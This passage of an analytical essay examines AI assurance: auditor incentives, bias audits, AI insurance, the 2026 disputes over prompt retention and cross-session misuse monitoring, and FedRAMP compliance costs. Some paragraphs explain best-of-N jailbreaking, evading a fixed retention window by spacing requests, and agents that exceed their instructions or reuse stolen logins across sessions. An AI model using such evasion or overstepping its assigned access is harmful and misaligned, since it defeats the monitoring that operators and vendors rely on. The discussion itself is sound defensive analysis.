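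A certificate can even attract less trustworthy firms. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) used a separate database of website safety to compare sites that displayed the TRUSTe privacy seal with sites that didn't. It reported that the certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The seal was cheap and the checks were light, so it was worth most to sites that had a reason to look more honest than they were. In 2014 TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped annual rechecks more than 1,000 times.

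### Auditors whom the vendor pays

A vendor chooses and pays its own SOC 2 auditor, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient one.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants polluted less.

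The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The conflict of interest is, if anything, worse for SOC 2 auditors, because a software company's controls are harder to remeasure than smokestack emissions and nobody repeats the auditor's tests soon afterwards.

Accountants had been complaining about SOC 2 for some time. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, describes dozens of software companies that help vendors prepare for an examination. Many save time by pulling evidence directly from the vendor's systems. Some also promise results within weeks or even hours and refer clients to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical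 apart from the logo. The accountants quoted compete with those firms and want to charge more, but their complaint is easy to check, and the AICPA later told reviewers to check it.

A month after that article, one or more former customers of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, made a much more serious accusation in anonymous reports published under the name DeepDelver. They alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent clients to audit firms that approved it without proper testing. By their count, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical mistakes, according to an opinion piece in Corporate Compliance Insights by the head of another vendor.

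Delve's founders deny the accusations. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), they called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious actor, and co-founder Karun Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which the other founder, Selin Kocalar, described as "parting ways".

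The press coverage confirms that the accusations were made, that the founders rejected them and that Y Combinator dropped the company, but it doesn't establish fraud. Similar wording alone wouldn't prove much, since small software firms often run on the same cloud with the same controls. The allegations also include identical test results and conclusions written before the tests, which would be stronger evidence if confirmed.

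Delve's customers have a problem whichever account is right. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certificate is flawed, the liability may fall on the companies that relied on it. A hospital, for example, can't answer a regulator by pointing to a dashboard from its vendor's compliance supplier.

The AICPA responded by tightening peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who suspects a problem should compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

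This should catch the crudest cases, but it won't show buyers how often a given auditor finds something wrong, which is what they most need to know. Suppose that half of all vendors are careful and that careful vendors always pass. If an auditor also passes half of the careless ones, a third of its clean reports go to careless vendors. If it passes only a tenth of them, the share is one in eleven. The two auditors' reports look the same, and accounting firms don't publish how often they find problems.

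### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. If a tool selects 40% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the auditor divides 24 by 40 and reports an impact ratio of 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although someone could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

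For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer may have no such tool, or may have decided that its recruiters give decisions enough attention that the law doesn't apply. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases from a violation.

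This also removes most of the pressure to publish. If silence reliably indicated a bad audit, employers with good results would publish to avoid suspicion. When silence could have many explanations, an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can keep quiet with little consequence, and so can one with a ratio of 0.95 whose lawyers see no benefit in publishing.

Enforcement didn't add much pressure. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but when the state's auditors examined the same 32, they found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance. When the comptroller's staff called the city's general help line about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls.

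An audit is informative only if someone other than the audited firm decides who needs one and someone notices when it's missing. A bank that buys AI can do both for its vendors by naming the report it wants in the contract and refusing to sign without it, but job applicants in New York have no such power.

### Whether insurers are better judges

An insurer should care more than an auditor about whether a vendor's controls work, because the insurer pays if the vendor later has a disaster, while the auditor is paid either way.

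Cyber insurance gives this argument some support. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's policy because the manufacturer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. However, Travelers had relied on the manufacturer's own answers when it sold the policy and discovered the problem only after an attack, so an insurer with strict requirements may still learn too late that a customer doesn't meet them.

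Many insurers have so far preferred not to assess AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted a far broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability, which covers any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. The example bank should read its renewal documents carefully, because a policy that covers a loan officer's wrongful refusal may not cover the same refusal by an AI agent.

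Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before insuring it. The voice company ElevenLabs later bought the first policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. That policy covers what ElevenLabs' agents do when customers deploy them. Such policies may cover only the vendor's losses, so customers have reason to check whether their own would be covered too.

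Insurers don't appear to have a common requirement for logs or certificates. AIUC's certificate gives access to its insurance, and its standard includes logging what the agent does. With other policies, customers may not realise they need logs until they make a claim. If a policy pays when a tool's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%, the customer has to prove both figures, which requires records from before the drop.

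AIUC has more than one interest in whether an agent is certified. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while approved auditors gather the evidence. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and companies that build agents on Anthropic's models are likely customers for the certificate. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when they took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and gave much of it ratings that were far too high. AIUC's founders reply that, unlike the rating agencies, they would lose money on a bad agent. That reply is weaker if larger insurers pay most of the claims and AIUC earns a commission, because AIUC would then gain more from issuing another certificate than it would lose if the agent turned out to be bad.

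Even an insurer with the right incentives needs losses to learn from, and there have been few. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined policies filed with American state regulators and found that some insurers had based their early prices on what competitors charged. AI insurers are at about that stage. If one of them insured 50 agents for a year and had no claims, the result would be consistent with a wide range of risks. It would happen about 60% of the time if each agent's true risk of a claim were 1% a year, but the risk could also be nearly 6%. The insurer couldn't tell whether its premiums were too high or too low, let alone whether the certified agents were safer than the rest.

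The growth in lawsuits over generative AI will provide more data, but some of it will concern models that vendors have already replaced. Losses may also come all at once, because a thousand agents built on one model can all make the same mistake after an update, unlike house fires in different towns, which are mostly independent. An insurer could have few claims for five years and then large losses in a single week, so a low premium for certified agents wouldn't yet be much evidence that the certificate works.

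## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' prompts

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention, the commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing them, on its two most capable models. The company began restoring it less than three months later. Buyers can react to a change in data terms within days, and this is the most direct test so far of whether such terms affect competition between AI vendors, though other events that summer may also have affected competition.

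### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The 30-day storage rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and limits Mythos 5 to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and outputs from either model would be stored for 30 days on every platform. Zero-retention agreements still covered older Claude models.

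Most customers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had zero retention for their own software, for the coding tool Claude Code, or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. If the example bank were an Anthropic customer, its general assistant would have got Fable 5 without any configuration, but its credit agent could have used the model only if the bank gave up zero retention on loan applicants' financial details.

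Anthropic's reason was that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests". One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each prompt without retaining it can't distinguish the 300th attempt from the first. Anthropic also mentioned espionage by governments and extortion with stolen data, which may involve many requests that look harmless individually.

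This is a good argument for keeping some record for a while, but it doesn't show that the record must last 30 days or that Anthropic must hold it. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic never claimed the analysis needed exactly 30 days. An attacker can also outlast any fixed period by spacing out the steps. Five steps taken eight days apart span 32 days, so a 30-day record never contains all five.

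Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the data by default. Only a small group of approved reviewers could open conversations, for example after an automated system had flagged them. Anthropic logged each access in a form the reviewers could not alter.

It was harder to find out where the data went. In a popular forum post, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, TomAnthony quoted Amazon's warning to users of Bedrock, its service for running AI models, that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". But according to Anthropic's instructions, data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. The arrangement may have changed between the two statements, but a bank that read both would have had opposite answers about whether its data left AWS, and where data goes is one of the first things an examiner asks.

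### Microsoft's restriction on its own staff

Two days after the launch, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) relayed reports that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule. Microsoft worried that staff would share confidential information with the model, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. The Free Press Journal reported that the block applied only to the list of models in the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and that employees could still choose other Claude models, which had zero retention.

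Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to its cloud customers, though those with zero retention had to create a separate subscription to use it. A cloud company can reasonably let customers make their own decisions about their data, even if its lawyers decide differently about its source code.

The restriction is good evidence that a large, well-advised buyer took the rule seriously. It does little to show that Anthropic lost money, because an engineer who switched from Fable 5 to an older Claude model was still using Claude. Microsoft could also offer staff its own products instead, so caution was easier for it than it would have been for most companies.

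### OpenAI's answer

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but considered the rule essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

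The condition about competitors is important because a bank could leave a vendor that kept prompts for 30 days for a rival that didn't. Each vendor therefore had a reason to wait for another to adopt the rule first, even if all of them believed it made the world safer. If every leading vendor adopted it, a bank that wanted the best model would have to accept that its prompts were stored.

On 19 August, about a week after the risk report, OpenAI instead promised to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing.

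OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the threat. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Together, the questions could point to an attack. The companies disagreed about who should hold the record that connects the conversations.

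Under zero retention, Private Safety Processing works like this:

1. The customer's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing automated checks examine it on its own.
2. The prompt and response stay in encrypted storage that the customer controls.
3. Automated systems analyse related interactions together and look for signs of misuse, or of an agent that has exceeded its instructions.
4. If they find something, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only its category and severity.
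5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share them if it wants to appeal.

OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

Software has to read the prompts in step 3, so the scheme is private only if OpenAI's staff can't see that software's working data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that can help. Confidential computing processes data in a protected part of a chip that even the machine's operator can't see into. Remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates and appeals among the remaining difficulties. An update changes the program that the customer verified, and an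 appeal is awkward when OpenAI can't see the conversation that triggered the alert.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it. According to Gogia in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Anthropic at that point wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. Gogia also warned that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. The example bank would still need its own audit trail.

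### Anthropic's substitute

On 1 September, thirteen days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the arrangement that Wells Fargo's security chief praised. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the new arrangement was ready.

Anthropic can't have designed all of this in thirteen days. Help Net Security reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had spent months working on it with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes conversations with every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide, and with a quarter of the Fortune 100. The banks' objections came before OpenAI's promise, though the promise may have brought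 the announcement forward or prompted the offer of zero retention in the meantime.

Those objections were more about Anthropic holding the data than about the 30 days. A firm that entrusts its data to a new company may have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. Many firms also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lacked the clearance that the firms' own reviewers already have for that work.

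The new safeguards store prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen logins, and agents that break into systems their users never asked them to access. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can fetch from storage or load into its monitoring software.

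The public beta opened in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data has reached the customer's storage. Amazon runs the safeguards for Bedrock customers and keeps the data within its own environment, which removes the confusion that arose in June. Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages. Microsoft's customers do not yet have this option.

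| | Private Safety Processing, with zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer | The customer, in Amazon's or Google's cloud |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What automated review reads | Related prompts and responses | Prompts and responses in a rolling window |
| What the customer gets | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
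| What the vendor's staff can see | Category and severity | No conversation content |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| Who pays | The customer provides the storage; OpenAI's announcement gives no price | The customer pays its cloud company; Anthropic charges nothing |

The two systems are now very similar. The Stack noted that Anthropic's customers still have to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor. So the industry responded to the dispute by keeping the prompts but storing them on the customer's side.

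### What the safeguards cost the example bank

Storing a month of the credit agent's text would cost the bank less than ten cents, before charges for reading and moving the data.

Staffing is the expensive part of the new arrangement. Anthropic's reviewers would have looked at suspicious conversations under the June rule, but now the bank has to employ someone who can tell an engineer testing its defences from a thief using that engineer's login, and who is available when the alert arrives. Gogia's view of OpenAI's system, that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer, applies here too.

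The bank would also lose some functions. Under the safeguards, Anthropic refuses new batches of overnight requests and won't run agents on its hosted service. If the bank uses its own encryption key, the most capable models can't produce structured outputs, which are answers in fixed fields. A credit agent may well need these so that the loan software can read its recommendation. The bank would have to give up the key, do without the feature, or write its own program to check the format.

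The contract should also specify whether Anthropic can still keep flagged prompts for up to two years. Keeping them would be hard to reconcile with a system in which Anthropic keeps no copy and the customer handles the flags.

### The terms that remain

Anthropic has made exceptions to the 30-day rule but has not repealed it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models the rule applies to and defines them as those with a substantial step up in capability and a higher risk if misused.

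| Covered models | Date of designation |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 |

Storage for at least 30 days is still the default for all six. The temporary offer of zero retention covers only the three Fable models, and only when customers use them in their own internal business applications. However, Anthropic has let some companies that build products on Claude extend the offer to their business customers. The bank's credit agent would probably qualify as internal because loan officers use it, but a chatbot for borrowers probably would not. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer.

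OpenAI's promise has conditions as well. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, as long as it notifies the customer in writing beforehand. It can then apply one of two other settings:

- **Private Retention** stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure. Nobody at OpenAI may read it unless the law requires this. The terms set no condition for imposing it apart from the notice.
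- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep and read content that its software flags as a possible violation. OpenAI may impose it only if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

Either setting could disrupt a customer's software. OpenAI lists 13 endpoints as eligible for zero retention but only three as eligible for the replacements, and those three don't include the endpoints for transcribing speech or generating images.

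A bank that chose OpenAI in August because of its promise could therefore lose zero retention later, even if nothing changes for other customers. Anthropic's rule is easier to anticipate because it applies to a published list of models. With either vendor, a bank should negotiate a notice period and keep a second model tested and ready in case the terms change.

### Whether Anthropic lost sales

Buyers clearly got Anthropic to change its terms. Anthropic announced a replacement for the rule after it had been in force for 84 days, and acknowledged that many regulated firms had found it difficult to use models that stored their data. CX Today interpreted the reversal as a sign that enterprise customers had begun to influence how AI companies design their safety systems, which seems right.

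No public figures on revenue, usage or switching show that customers left Anthropic because of the rule, or that OpenAI gained from its promise. Customers with zero retention could stay on older Claude models, so Anthropic may have lost only the difference between what they would have spent on Fable 5 and what they spent on the model they already had.

CX Today went further and overstated the problem, reporting that banks, hospitals and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing such data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The GDPR has no general ban on storing prompts for 30 days. The obstacles that Anthropic's customers described were mostly internal rules and contracts, and a firm can renegotiate a contract if it wants a model badly enough.

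Overall sales figures for the summer wouldn't settle the question anyway. Anthropic withdrew both models on the evening of 12 June, with a statement that referred to the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July (Lutkus, 2026, *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*). In the week of the launch, AI researchers and developers were also angry about limits on the model's capabilities, disclosed in a paragraph of its 319-page safety document (Fortune, 2026). The September release came with a new model and responded to complaints about price and safeguards as well as retention, so a rise in sales that autumn could have had any of these causes.

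Anthropic could use its own data to separate the effect of the data terms from the effects of the new model and the new price. The rule changed the terms only for customers with zero retention, so Anthropic could compare them with similar customers whose data it had always stored. As an invented example, suppose the zero-retention group sent 10% of its Claude usage to Fable models in August and 35% in October, while the comparison group went from 40% to 45%. The new model and the new price were available to both groups, so they might explain the comparison group's 5-point rise. The other 20 points of the zero-retention group's 25-point rise would be a fair estimate of the effect of the data terms. To find out whether the rule had reduced its sales, and not just moved customers between its own models, Anthropic would also need to know what both groups spent with competitors.

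Anthropic had reasons to give way besides lost sales. It had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the June launch, and a company preparing to go public would want to avoid complaints from every large US bank about its best product. The risk of losing customers can lead a vendor to change its terms before any customer leaves.

The customers' statements suggest that custody was a hurdle requirement for at least some work. One firm told Anthropic that the safeguards let it use AI in parts of the business where it previously couldn't. But Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and the firms it consulted were large and had volunteered their time. Nobody has reported what a typical hospital or regional insurer thought of the rule. Competition should make a required feature free, as this one was, although Anthropic might have waived the charge simply to end the argument.

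### A better design or a weaker safeguard

On a favourable reading, competition led to a better design. Anthropic found a real security gap and filled it in a way that many customers couldn't accept. Those customers and a rival pushed it towards a design that can still detect patterns across sessions but leaves the data with its owner. The new design may also protect more people. A bank that rejected the June rule and stayed on an older model with zero retention had only single-request checks. If it now moves to Fable 5.2 with the new safeguards, its traffic will get cross-session monitoring for the first time.

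The less favourable reading is based on the autumn, when Anthropic relaxed the storage requirement before the substitute was ready. In August, it had considered storage essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. Yet from 1 September until the beta opened in late November, about twelve weeks, eligible customers could use its most capable public models with zero retention and without the new safeguards. In November, Anthropic extended the same offer to Fable 5.2, a newer model. Pogorelec cites a real example of the danger from Anthropic's own September report, which describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and reused stolen passwords between sessions.

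Anthropic limited the risk by choosing which customers were eligible, restricting most of them to internal use and keeping its real-time checks running. A large bank's staff are also less likely to plan a cyberattack than an anonymous customer with a new account. But a stolen login is dangerous because it belongs to a trusted customer, and checks on single requests are least effective against someone using one.

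The permanent design has its own weakness, because it relies on the customer to investigate alerts and act on them. A bank that finds a thief using its account will want to stop the thief at once, but a company whose own managers are misusing the model may ignore or delete the alert. OpenAI can at least act on the category and severity it receives. Anthropic still enforces its usage policy, but its staff can't read the conversations to check what the customer tells them.

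For a regulated bank with a competent security team, the new arrangement is probably better than the June rule, because it provides similar monitoring without a vendor holding another copy of the data. The twelve weeks before it are harder to defend, because Anthropic would have had no stored prompts to search for an attack that its real-time checks missed. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited that period.

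## Whether assurance costs favour large vendors

Anthropic spent months working with the largest US banks to design a new way to store prompts, then charged nothing extra for it. A company with thousands of business customers can absorb that expense, but a start-up with ten would have to recover it from those ten or stop selling to banks. Buyers who demand more assurance may therefore end up with fewer vendors to choose from.

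### When entering a regulated market pays

A vendor gains by entering a regulated market if

m × R > F

R is the revenue a vendor expects from regulated customers, m is the fraction of that revenue left after the cost of serving them, and F is the fixed cost of assurance, which doesn't change with the number of customers. Audits, certificates and a separate copy of the product for government users are mostly fixed costs, while the cost of log storage mostly grows with use.

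Suppose the fixed cost of assurance, F, is $1 million a year. A vendor with 500 regulated customers has to recover $2,000 a year from each, while a vendor with ten has to recover $100,000. If a typical customer pays $50,000 a year and the vendor keeps 70% of that, the vendor needs 29 customers to cover F.

New vendors are also less sure of their revenue. Suppose a start-up and an established vendor would each win 60 customers if banks liked their product, and earn $2.1 million after the cost of serving them. The established vendor already knows the banks and thinks it has a 90% chance of this, so it expects $1.89 million and enters. The start-up thinks it has a 40% chance, so it expects $840,000 and stays out, even though its product may be just as good. A bank that wanted the start-up's product could solve this by agreeing to buy it once the start-up is certified.

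The model somewhat exaggerates the disadvantage of being small. Large vendors have more products to certify, so their fixed cost is higher. A start-up can also sell to unregulated companies first and pay for certificates when it can afford them.

### What it costs to sell to the US government

Few assurance costs are public, but some figures are available for FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives estimates from eight cloud companies, three of them small businesses, of what they had spent on authorisation. The estimates ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totalled about $12.4 million, an average of roughly $1.5 million per company.

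Much of the range comes from differences in what the companies counted. One reported about $367,000 but included only the outside assessor's fee. A small business that reported $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. The true minimum is therefore probably well above $300,000. Years earlier, FedRAMP's director used data from four companies to estimate a median of $2.25 million, plus $1 million a year for monitoring, according to ExecutiveGov.

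Most vendors also needed a federal agency to sponsor them, which typically cost the agency between $69,000 and $400,000. Other agencies could then reuse the authorisation, so each had a reason to wait for another to sponsor the vendor. Four of the companies that GAO questioned, two of them small, had trouble finding a sponsor. Vendors that already sold to the government presumably had less trouble.

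At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, a new vendor could also expect the process to take two to three years, according to FedRAMP (2025). A start-up might have run out of money before it could sell anything to an agency.

### What the FedRAMP reform changed

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new process that relies less on long written descriptions of security and more on measurements that software can check. The programme office can also certify some products itself, so those vendors no longer need a sponsor.

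The new entry level, Class A, may help small vendors most. A company can apply with the SOC 2 Type II report that many business customers already ask for. Once it has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class, according to FedRAMP (2026). A start-up can therefore find out whether any agency wants its product before paying for the full assessment. In the entry model, this reduces risk as well as the initial cost.

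The number of authorised products has risen sharply, but new entry explains only part of the increase. FedRAMP's *Timeline* gives a record 144 authorisations in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with a little over 350 in the previous 13 years combined. Nearly 90 services were already waiting for a decision when that year began. Applications under the old process also grew. FedRAMP (2025) reported 69 by July, two more than in the whole of the previous record year.

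The new process has produced few full certificates so far. By early November 2026, seven products had reached Class A, and the search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certificate, roughly the old "moderate" level. ChatGPT held a Class C certificate from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products, including some from Anthropic and Cisco, had begun the process, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

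Perplexity is much smaller than Google or OpenAI, so its certificate is some evidence that size no longer decides which vendors are certified first. It hardly shows that a certificate pays for itself, since at Perplexity's federal price of $0.25 per agency, 400 agencies would bring in $100. The company must expect to earn its money back later, and wealthy investors make it easier to wait.

Large vendors can use the cheaper process too. In September 2025 FedRAMP added ChatGPT to a list of AI services that it prioritises. But large vendors will lose the advantage of already being certified. FedRAMP will accept no new certifications under the old process after 11 June 2027 and promises to keep existing ones active only until the end of 2028. Companies that paid millions for the old certificate will then have to qualify under the new rules, as newcomers do.

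Nobody outside the companies can tell how much cheaper the process has become. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that vendors report what they pay assessors, but it dropped the idea a month later after companies objected. Some commenters warned that firms might falsify the figures, according to FedRAMP's *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026). In July the programme also stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each product's certificate, according to the FedRAMP change log, so outsiders can count the vendors that enter the market but can't tell how much they sell.

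### Renting a certified environment

A small vendor can avoid part of the fixed cost by running its software in a cloud that has already passed a security assessment. The cloud company handles the physical security of the data centre and many of the controls on networks and servers. The vendor still has to secure its own software and decide who can log in.

Some companies specialise in providing certified environments to other vendors. Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service, reached FedRAMP's High level in June 2026 through Knox Systems (2026). A month later, an AI governance specialist reached the same level through a similar company, according to *JetStream Security Achieves FedRAMP Class D Certification Through Second Front* (2026). Both accounts are press releases, and Sierra is well funded, with investors valuing it at $10 billion in 2025. Still, they show that a vendor doesn't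 have to build the whole certified environment itself.

Renting turns part of the fixed cost into a cost per sale. Suppose a vendor keeps 70% of its revenue before assurance. It can spend $1 million a year on its own certified environment, or pay a host $200,000 a year plus 15% of its regulated revenue. (These fees are invented.)

| Regulated revenue per year | Profit with its own environment | Profit with a rented one |
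|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | −$650,000 | $75,000 |
| $2 million | $400,000 | $900,000 |
| $10 million | $6 million | $5.3 million |

The small vendor needs about $364,000 of revenue to enter if it rents an environment, compared with $1.43 million if it builds its own. The large vendor still earns more from each sale, and could use that margin to cut its prices. So renting can increase the number of vendors without making them equal competitors.

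Compliance software also cuts the cost by letting a vendor collect evidence once and use it for several certificates. Vanta's product covers more than 35 sets of requirements, including SOC 2 and FedRAMP, according to ExecutiveBiz. Reusing evidence helps small vendors, as long as somebody still tests the controls.

### The argument over the EU AI Act's costs

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU AI Act differ mostly in how much of the work they assume companies would have done anyway. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The study behind these figures also estimated that a company with no quality management system, the set of procedures for controlling how it designs and tests its products, would spend €193,000 to €330,000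 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used the larger number in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It put the cost to a small firm at up to €400,000, which would take 40% of the profit of a company with €10 million in sales and a 10% margin. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, whose think tank had worked on the Commission's study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the highest figures apply only to companies that aren't already doing any of the required work.

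Both sides are partly right, because the added cost depends on what a vendor already has. A medical device maker already has a quality system, and an AI vendor that sells to banks probably has parts of one. A five-person start-up that screens job applicants may have nothing. For that start-up, the quality system is a fixed cost of the kind that favours large vendors. A cost of €330,000 is 3.3% of annual sales for a company that sells €10 million a year and 0.03% for one that sells €1 billion.

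The Act makes some allowances for small companies, including simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The 2021 estimates also concern a draft that lawmakers later changed a good deal. Since the main high-risk duties haven't taken effect, nobody can yet compare these estimates with what companies spend.

### How privacy law affected new apps

The GDPR took effect in May 2018 and raised costs for many small software companies at once. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019.

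Their entry condition resembles the one above. A developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of developing it. The GDPR raised that cost and lowered expected revenue, because apps could use personal data less freely for advertising. For an app already on sale, the developer knows the revenue and only has to decide whether it justifies the cost of compliance.

After the GDPR took effect, over a third of existing apps disappeared and the rate at which new apps entered the market fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a higher entry cost also keeps out some that would have done well.

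The GDPR may not have caused the whole fall. The law covered any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever its developer was, so the researchers had no clean comparison group. In August 2018, Google also began to require new apps to support a recent version of Android, which may have discouraged some developers. The researchers' survey of 650 German app developers supports their explanation, though. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

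I expect assurance costs to affect AI vendors less than the GDPR affected app developers. Many apps earn almost nothing, so a modest legal bill can drive them out of the market, while a company that sells software to hospitals needs more resources to begin with. App developers also had to comply at once or leave, but an AI vendor can put off certification until it wants regulated customers. And the GDPR reduced what an app could earn from each user, whereas a certificate gives a vendor more customers to sell to. As with apps, though, some of the vendors that high costs keep out would have been good ones.

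### Buyers that keep the biggest names

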